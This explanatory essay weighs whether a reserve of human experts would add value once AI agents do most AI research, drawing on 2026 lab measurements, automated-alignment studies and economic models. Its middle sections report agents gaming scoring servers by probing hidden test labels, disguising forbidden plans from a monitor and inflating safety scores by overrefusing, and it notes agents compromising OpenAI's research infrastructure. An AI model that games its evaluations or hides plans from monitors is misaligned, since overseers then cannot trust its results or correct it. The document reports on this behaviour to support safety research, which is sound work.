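# Human Reserve Talent and Automated AI Researchers as Crunch-Time Capacity

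## Crunch time, human reserves and automated researchers

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Some of the people who plan for the risks of advanced AI expect this to lead to a short period, which they often call crunch time, when AI does most AI research and AI safety work has to happen fast. One way to prepare would be to line up skilled people in advance who could leave their jobs to help when it came. If an AI company or a government had a hundred outside experts on call when AI systems were doing most of the research, what would those experts change?

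Reserve experts might add little output, because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer largely by themselves, would already be writing the code and running the experiments. The experts could still be useful for judging whether to believe a result, or for telling an executive or a minister that something has to stop. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced roughly this kind of situation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on July 20 it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while teams rebuilt their work under tighter restrictions. A hundred vetted outsiders might have made the restart quicker or safer, or they might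 mostly have needed briefing from the staff who were already busiest.

### What the terms mean

*Crunch time* here means the months or few years in which AI sharply speeds up AI research, before AI systems become too powerful to control or correct. A *human reserve* is a group of people identified, and perhaps trained or vetted, in advance so that they can start urgent AI work at short notice. It could belong to a company, a charity or a state. One US proposal is for a reserve corps.

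*Surge staffing* means adding people quickly to a task during an emergency, whether or not anybody prepared a reserve. An organization can reassign its people to an emergency without having planned for it. BioNTech, for example, worked on cancer before it developed a Covid vaccine. The case for a reserve therefore depends on what preparation adds to hiring and reassigning people in a hurry.

An *automated researcher* is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets results with little human help. Companies use similar terms for weaker systems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. According to Fortune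 (2026), this system would choose its own research questions and run the experiments with less human guidance and supervision.

The other distinction is between capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which tries to make them behave as people intend, to detect when they do not, and to limit the damage when they fail. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "AI R&D" to mean scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Much of the daily work is the same in both kinds of research, including writing code, running training and taking measurements, so an agent that is good at one will probably be useful for the other. The main subject here is whether people in reserve would add to safety work, but most of the published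 evidence on automation concerns capability work or mixes the two.

### From a forum post to company plans

The phrase "crunch time" comes from LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. In March 2021, *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (Tyre, 2021) discussed a claim then common among people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They claimed that most alignment work would happen in the last few years before the deadline. If so, Tyre reasoned, the main job in 2021 was to equip whoever would be working then. Tyre used "final" to distinguish this last stretch, of a few months to a few years, from a looser use of "crunch time" for the whole century. Readers soon dropped "final".

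Tyre's suggestions were mostly for people already in the field. They should study now whatever they would otherwise have to learn in the final years, find out how much rest makes them most productive, and practice staying calm when the stakes are frightening. They would need access to the most advanced systems, and positions from which their work could influence the systems companies deployed. Tyre also expected the work to change. Alignment research in 2021 was largely abstract, partly because no powerful systems existed to experiment on. In the final years, researchers could experiment on systems capable enough to fail in realistic ways, and build theory from what they saw. New AI tools might arrive every month or faster, so researchers would also need to be good at learning them quickly.

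In the replies, one reader described a human reserve of people for whom alignment was not yet worth working on but would become the main focus once someone declared crunch time, "something akin to sleeper agents", and wanted a network ready to call on them. Another asked who would declare crunch time and on what evidence, and feared that, unless this was settled in advance, arguing over whether to activate the plan would use up much of the available time. A third said that colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, had discussed "fire drills" for it but had never run one.

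Deciding who declares the start of crunch time is no easier now. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed the section on automated research in an August 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reserve that waited for an official signal could still be waiting while such a disagreement went on.

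It is debatable why those last months should be worth more than earlier ones. *Slowing AI*, a short post about the value of time in crunch time, notes that people often assert this and lists what extra time might be used for. One use is paying the "alignment tax", the added cost of making a system safe. A developer can do this only once the system exists, which would give late work an advantage that early work could not replace. Other uses on the list, such as safety research in general and government responses, could benefit from extra time at any point.

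The expected source of crunch-time labor has changed since 2021. Tyre pictured a few hundred people working under enormous pressure with the help of new tools. One reply mentioned in passing that a superintelligence might solve most of one theoretical alignment problem by itself, and a similar idea, applied to much less powerful systems, has become company strategy. OpenAI says it is building an automated researcher partly because automated research could help solve alignment, and it expects the same system to serve as a safety researcher. It also acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely to full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their successors with no human intervention, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. A reserve of people was first proposed to address a shortage of researchers. If AI systems supply most of the research labor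 (the thinking and engineering, as distinct from computing power), the case for a reserve has to rest on a different shortage.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

The most direct estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It reports that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the same family of models did the work and judged who had led it. The share of work led by AI also doesn't measure the gain in speed, since a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and finish only slightly sooner if the other three quarters held everything up. The rise is more informative than the level, because a method that overstated Claude's share by the same factor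 in both months would still show a very large increase. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor measures like this one.

OpenAI measured time instead. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight running hours each, for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Ranked by agent use, the median researcher was consuming more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. The count misses some agent use.

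At OpenAI's ratio, the hundred experts would add little to a large research organization's total labor. In an illustrative organization of 1,000 people, agents would work 3,100 days for every 1,000 that people worked, so a hundred more people would add about 2.4% to the total. This assumes that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's. Running time does not measure this, since eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count in full.

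OpenAI also measured results to some extent. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company also sorted what its agents wrote by type of research activity, and high-level planning remained a very small share. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so it is hard to credit the agents with the whole increase.

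None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR tried to find out during 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

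Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep information from other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have still drawn strong conclusions from the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a naive extrapolation to mean that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, while allowing that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Whether a doubling counts as the sharp speedup that defines crunch time depends partly on where one draws the line, but on METR's central estimate, crunch time may already have begun.

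The plainest public account of what people still do is the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on November 30, 2026. According to the primer, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own. People set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The primer is an introduction for the public, and it gives no measurement of how much judging people do or how well they do it. The wording about people's role also closely follows a sentence that OpenAI published in September about its own staff, so the two probably should not count as independent observations. OpenAI's sentence adds that people also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

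### Two views of a human reserve

One view is that people become more valuable as AI labor grows. When machines take over part of a process, the parts they cannot do take up more of people's time and limit the speed of the whole, an effect OpenAI expects in AI research. People still have to direct the work, check it and decide what to do about it, and for safety work an institution needs people whose competence, loyalty and accountability it can rely on. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, places the bottleneck earlier, in turning a vague worry about AI into a precise question and in knowing which questions matter, and expects the value of senior researchers with good judgment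 to rise steeply as execution gets easier. Such people take years to develop, and vetting them also takes time. An institution that waits until crunch time to look for them will find that AI companies already employ many of them and that the others do not know the systems they would have to judge. On this view, a hundred well-chosen experts could make a large amount of AI work usable, but only an institution that prepared in advance would have them.

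The opposing view is that a reserve spends scarce preparation effort on research labor, which is about to become plentiful. METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so any coming shortage of human judgment has not yet slowed the pace. Experiments have already compared automated researchers with people on safety tasks, and in Anthropic's own tests Claude's choice of the next step in a research project compared better with the human researcher's in April 2026 than it had five months before. In March 2026 Africa forecast only that AI was unlikely to replace human judgment about research questions within 18 months, and a reserve would take much of that time to build. The same essay urges the field to stop funding implementation capacity, which is what many of a reserve's realistic recruits would offer. Most people with the rarer kind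 of judgment already work on the problem, so listing them in a reserve would not increase their number. Outsiders would also arrive without access to a company's internal tools or knowledge of them, and would take up the time of insiders who had both. The money and attention could go instead to making AI labor useful for safety. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) recommends speeding up the AI applications that help most against catastrophic risks, planning for a world with abundant cognition, and getting ready to help with automation. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra has addressed a version of the same choice that funders face. On this view the hundred experts would do more good by spending the months before crunch time preparing the tasks, data and tests that automated researchers will need.

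## What automated researchers can already do on measurable safety tasks

The argument that AI labor will make reservists redundant is easiest to test on *measurable tasks*, research tasks where a score or a mechanical check can establish success. Two 2026 studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers working on AI safety, compared AI agents with people on such tasks, and the agents scored higher in both. The implications for a reserve depend a good deal on what the people had a chance to do and on who built the tests.

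### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and researchers can study this problem in advance by having a small model teach a larger one. The small model labels examples, for instance by picking the better of two chat replies, and the larger model trains on those labels, some of which are wrong. If the training method is poor, the larger model mostly learns the small model's mistakes, but with a good method it becomes more accurate than the small model because the labels bring out abilities it already had.

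Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Call the weak teacher's accuracy W, the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels S, and the accuracy it would reach after training on correct labels C. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. For example, if the teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on correct labels would get 80%, a student that gets 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

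Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four previously published methods on the chat task, reaching a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, code storage, and a server that returned the PGR for any predictions it submitted. The models were small enough (half a billion parameters for the teacher, four billion for the student) that a training run took less than two hours. The agents proposed methods, tested them, analyzed failures and read one another's results. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in AI use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

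If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, their seven days came to 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the August study's rate of $150 an hour for human researchers. By this rough estimate, the agents cost about as much as the people, worked seven times as many hours and recovered four times as much of the gap. The agents could also build on the code for the people's four methods, which explains part of their lead.

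Nine copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), explains that each agent therefore got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that look inside a model. Without these hints, the agents quickly settled on similar approaches and reached only about three times the human score. More detailed guidance made results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents with no workflow. A large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand led to much worse results, partly because many of the ideas sounded principled but failed. A short list of loose suggestions did help, and one knowledgeable person could probably write such a list in an afternoon.

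The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a math version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. On a coding version, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program against tests. Others trained the same model from many random starting values and kept whichever version happened to score best. Agents also extracted the labels of the five test examples they were least sure of by submitting predictions to the scoring server, flipping one answer, and resubmitting to see how the score changed. When the researchers patched the setup, the agents found new loopholes. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

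Unlimited access to the scoring server probably inflated the 0.97 even for honest agents, because they could tune their methods to the test. Results on tasks the agents had not optimized for are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' top methods from the chat task to math and coding, changing only the settings. The better one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where the human result was about half that. The other scored 0.75 on math and made performance worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

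The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its products. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* led with this failure and said the effect had vanished in production. The trial was limited, though. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well short of the best. They tried it with only one simple way of reading the model's preferences, and they suspect that this was the problem. They also accept a more general explanation, that agents find tricks that depend on the particular models and data they are given. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, and a developer in a hurry would need to know.

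### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) expanded the number of problems studied from one to ten in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Each was a bad behavior that developers try to train out of a model, such as sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) or prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). Other researchers had already published benchmarks, or standard tests, for all ten.

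A run on one failure began with a literature search, in which four AI agents wrote a shared survey of known methods with enough detail to reproduce each one. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Each got a briefing that defined the failure, named the benchmarks and gave the model's current scores, but contained no test questions. Each agent read the survey and the leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up its favorite as a short paper before it had any results. A monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected it if the method trained on benchmark data or borrowed answers from a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper.

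Each approved method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on a single AI chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result and the code were posted to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The agent then started a new session with notes on what it had already tried. This continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. Nine of the ten runs tested between 151 and 221 methods each.

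A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares as a geometric mean, multiplying them together and taking the root. Shares of 80%, 50% and 20% give 43%, less than their ordinary average of 50%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the whole score is zero, so a method can't win by fixing one test and neglecting the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

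The best method closed more than half the gap on six of the ten failures and at least a quarter of it on all ten. The last column of the table shows how long the five agents took to beat the best idea from a group of human researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the failures.

| Failure | Gap closed by agents' best method | Human ideas | Hours until agents passed the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
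| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | none | |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | none | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | none | |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The improvements carried over to tests the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model draws another into difficult conversations and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The trained models did better on almost every failure.

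The size of the improvement varied, and the benchmark score did not predict it well. The best prompt-injection method lowered the Petri rating from 8.7 to 2.1. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks but lowered the Petri rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, so the model was still fairly dishonest in open conversation. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues checked only these two failures this way and leave open why the gains flattened. The models may have been too small to become much safer, or they may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks.

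As a side effect, performance on instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for damage did not flag these drops because it used too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. An earlier version of the paper, which had "reliably" in its title, described the methods as preserving general capability. The current version uses "largely preserving", which fits the numbers better.

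After the runs, a monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39, or 2.4%, as cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to leave such plans visible in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

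### How the people compared

The human side of the August study is the closest available thing to a trial of reservists. A contractor recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI to find papers and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every submission. The group produced 30 ideas, which the researchers then implemented and scored.

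The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For reward hacking and social bias, none of the human ideas scored above zero. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%.

That last comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the average of the agents' *best* methods against the average of *all* the human ideas. When Anthropic compares best with best, the agents' deception method is only 20% ahead. The two methods were also similar, since both used the model's own honest answers to train it to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agent had added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything it read.

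The people could not see a score and try again. An agent team had roughly 150 attempts with feedback after each, and its reported result is the best of them, which is biased upward because scores vary partly by luck. The human proposal for deception described its training settings as "starting values to tune", but its author could not tune them. This matters more with a geometric mean, since a nearly right idea that misses on one benchmark gets zero. Almost any researcher would have changed something after seeing that zero. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents. They also point out that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. But a reserve would probably recruit people much like the 28, since the researchers at leading companies are already working there.

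The agents cost less than human researchers even after some correction. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. The $4 covers only the fee for using the AI model, while April's $22 also included the computing for experiments. Running five agents for the full 48 hours at $4 would cost $960, plus about 75 hours of chip time to train 150 methods. One human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200 before any training, so a developer could fill most of a leaderboard with agents' methods for about the price of one untested human idea.

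To test whether human ideas were still useful as starting points, the researchers launched 30 new runs that each began from one of the human proposals, with instructions to implement it faithfully and then improve on it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, the researchers also tried giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

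This seems to contradict the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. The literature survey is one likely reason. The April agents started from the code for a few methods, whereas the August agents all had a detailed account of what the field had already tried, so one more human proposal added little. Human researchers had written nearly everything in that survey. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used variations of a single published technique. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising, the agents produced more novel ones, which made behavior much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The experiment shows that agents didn't need a fresh idea from a person with 2.5 years in the field on problems that the field had already written a lot about.

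The models in the main experiments had only two to seven billion parameters, and the April study's failed trial on Sonnet 4 is a reason to be careful about scaling up. Chen and colleagues ran one test closer to real use. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and asked it to fix all ten failures at once by writing training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closes 72%. The 65% is striking for a set of about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already had some alignment-related training, and the score comes from the same kind of audit that the agent was optimizing against.

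People also made the tests. They chose which failures to work on, and before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers to check whether the labels were right and whether the questions brought out the behavior. This care was useful, since optimizing for one benchmark may not help on others. When Chen and colleagues had three teams of agents each optimize for a single jailbreak benchmark, every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks not used in training.

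Another human precaution mattered in a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters. The easiest way for the agents to raise the safety score was to make the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had added a check for this in advance, and it contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections, including that of a submission that scored 48, more than twice the best passing score. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a model that had an excellent score but was less useful.

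### Reservists as extra experimenters

If a reservist's job is to think of a training method, run it and check the score, an agent can now do that job. The comparisons are unfair to people in several ways, but that probably doesn't close such a wide cost gap. A hundred reservists at $150 an hour would cost $120,000 for an eight-hour day. At April's rate, which includes computing for experiments, the same money buys about 5,450 agent-hours, enough to run 227 agents for 24 hours. The reservists would also need chips for their experiments, and in crunch time they would compete with the agents for them.

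It is also unclear whether a developer would want many more experimenters, human or automated. In a week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions produced nothing better. In the deception result, the method that topped the leaderboard was no more honest in conversation than a middling one. Together, these results suggest that agents produce more attempts than the tests can usefully distinguish. How quickly extra labor stops helping also depends on computing power and on the work that agents can't do.

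Chen and colleagues imagine people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people then refining what the agents find. Neither study tested the refining step, so it is unknown whether an experienced person can improve on the agents' best method. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare agents working alone with a person directing agents, as a reservist presumably would.

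Both studies also chose problems that suit agents. Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single, objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems do not. For those, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, predicts that agents' mistakes will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. The case that agents can replace human experimenters is strong where someone has already built a good test. Building one takes people who know what bad behavior looks like and how a model might hide it. Most of that work has to happen before the agents start, which is a reason to put the hundred experts to work before crunch time.

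## How human and AI labor combine

People could accept every result from those experiments and still disagree about a reserve. Much of this dispute is about the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input (here AI labor) can replace another (here human labor).

### Adding or multiplying

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and success depends only on whether people and AI systems together do enough of it. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI systems as they would graduate students, so progress depends on how well people can direct the AI's research and judge the results. The better people understand the problem, the more each unit of AI labor achieves. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that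 research experience gained now could mean ten times as much output at crunch time, though nobody has measured such a multiplier.

In this model, human understanding multiplies AI labor, so the model is a stronger case for training people than for adding them to a list. A hundred reservists with outdated knowledge of the field would add little understanding. Anthropic's research on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the model some support, since the agent did more good work for workers who brought more understanding to it. One reader of the post warned that the multiplier can be negative for some people. This reader found AI useful only on questions whose answers they almost knew already, because it usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one.

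Another reader doubted that the multiplier would last. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem could study that problem now, to supervise the AI's work on it later, or could work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having models debate each other. The reader expected oversight work to help more, because a shortage of knowledgeable supervisors would soon pass, while a developer that could not safely deploy its best models would remain stuck. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can yet measure the chance that a deployment ends in catastrophe, so nobody could tell when oversight had become good enough, and that learning to measure it would take fundamental research. If the reader is right, the case for a reserve of knowledgeable people weakens as oversight tools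 improve.

### A worked example

Economists often use a single formula that covers both models and everything between them:

Y = [a·H^r + (1 − a)·A^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, H is experienced human labor, counted in people, and A is AI labor, counted in researcher-equivalents, each of which does as much research work as one human researcher. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily human labor counts. The exponent r sets how well one kind of labor replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that if AI labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labor, a company trying to keep its costs down will use about 2% more AI labor per person.

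When r is 1, the elasticity is infinite and the formula becomes a weighted sum, the additive model. As r approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and output becomes H^a × A^(1 − a), a multiplicative form. When r is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the two kinds of labor are complements, so more of one adds little output without more of the other.

As an illustration, suppose a developer has 50 experienced people and 10,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labor. A reserve adds the equivalent of 50 more experienced people, for example 100 outside experts who each count for half an insider. The table compares the gain from the reserve with the gain from doubling AI labor instead, assuming a = 0.5.

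| Elasticity | r | Gain from 50 more people | Gain from doubling AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (additive) | 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.5% | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 99% | 0.25% |

At an elasticity of 2, the formula averages the square roots of the two inputs and squares the result. The square root of 50 is 7.07 and that of 10,000 is 100, so output is 53.5 squared, or about 2,866. With 100 people it is 55 squared, or 3,025, which is 5.5% more. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2HA/(H + A), and going from 50 to 100 people raises output from 99.5 to 198. Adding fifty people barely changes output in the additive case but doubles it in the last row, where another 10,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labor would add almost nothing.

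### When people limit output

The strictest version of the multiplicative view is a bottleneck:

Output = min(A, s·H)

Here s is the *span of oversight*, the amount of AI research labor that one experienced person can direct and check properly. Output is the smaller of the AI labor available, A, and the amount people can oversee, s·H, so a reserve adds output only while A exceeds s·H. With s = 20, the 50 people can use only 1,000 of the 10,000 researcher-equivalents, and adding the reserve doubles this to 2,000. If better tools raise s to 200, the original 50 people can oversee all 10,000, and the reserve adds nothing.

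Between these cases the reserve is partly useful. With s = 150, the 50 people can oversee 7,500, and the reserve raises output by a third, to 10,000, at which point all the AI labor is in use. Better tools do not make the reserve permanently unnecessary, because AI labor is also growing. If s rose to 200 while A rose to 20,000, the 50 people could again oversee only half of the AI labor, and the reserve would again double output.

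The span can also fall. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) lists influences in both directions. Automated monitoring and the time people save on coding increase their capacity for oversight. That capacity may shrink if AI research becomes harder to understand, for instance because it uses unfamiliar mathematics, or if people stop doing hands-on work and no longer know their own systems well enough to spot errors. How much one person can check needs to be measured, and reserve members may differ a lot from insiders. If a hundred outsiders could each direct only 5 researcher-equivalents, they would add 500 to the original 1,000. If briefing them also took a fifth of the insiders' time, the company would lose 200 of the original 1,000, and the net gain would be 30% instead of 100%.

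The formula assumes that unchecked work is worth nothing. A company can use such work anyway, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect many to do so. In their theory, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience, falls much more slowly. Human verification becomes the scarce input and limits the real value the economy gets from AI. But a company may still profit from deploying unverified work if others bear the harm from its hidden errors. If so, when A exceeds s·H, the first sign could be less thorough checking while recorded output keeps rising. That seems to be happening in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI projects now leave about half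 as many comments per line as in early 2024.

Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and do not estimate anyone's span. They predict that automating entry-level jobs will shrink the future supply of verifiers just as verifiers become more valuable, because people learn to verify work by first doing the routine version of it. That could make a reserve hard to refill.

### When experiments are the limit

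AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and adding researchers, whether human or AI, does not make an experiment run faster. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the research labor by 900. The researchers thought AI progress might become between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

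If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of research labor, their range corresponds to an exponent between about 0.10 and 0.44. Doubling all research labor would then speed up progress by between 7% and 36%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, quotes a more generous rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on computing power. Even by that rule, doubling labor speeds up research by 46%. So if the reserve doubled properly supervised research labor, as in the bottleneck example, the pace of progress would still fall well short of doubling.

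Computing power can go into the bottleneck formula as a third limit:

Output = min(A, s·H, C)

C is the amount of research labor that the available chips can keep supplied with experiments. In the example with s = 20, if C is 800, output is 800 with or without the reserve, and extra AI labor doesn't help. If C is 1,500, the reserve raises output from 1,000 to 1,500, which is half the increase it would produce with unlimited chips.

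AI labor runs on chips, so using more of it can leave fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research, so outsiders can't tell how close this competition for chips is to slowing experiments.

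Experienced people might still help by getting more from each experiment, for example by stopping bad runs early or choosing better ones. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices would make a big difference.

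Safety work may also need fewer chips than the capability work these researchers had in mind. One of them said that fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with further training, is limited more by talent than by computing power, and Chen and colleagues' agents needed few chips to test their methods. Checking whether such a method works on a model the size of a commercial product takes far more computing power. The agents' method that failed on Sonnet 4 shows why a developer would need to run those checks. A shortage of chips could therefore slow people's work confirming safety methods even if it doesn't slow the agents' search for them.

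### Estimates of the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labor and computing power replace each other in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all, to measure how far each company shifted from staff to computing power as chips became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift means that the two replace each other easily. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make labor and computing power strong substitutes.

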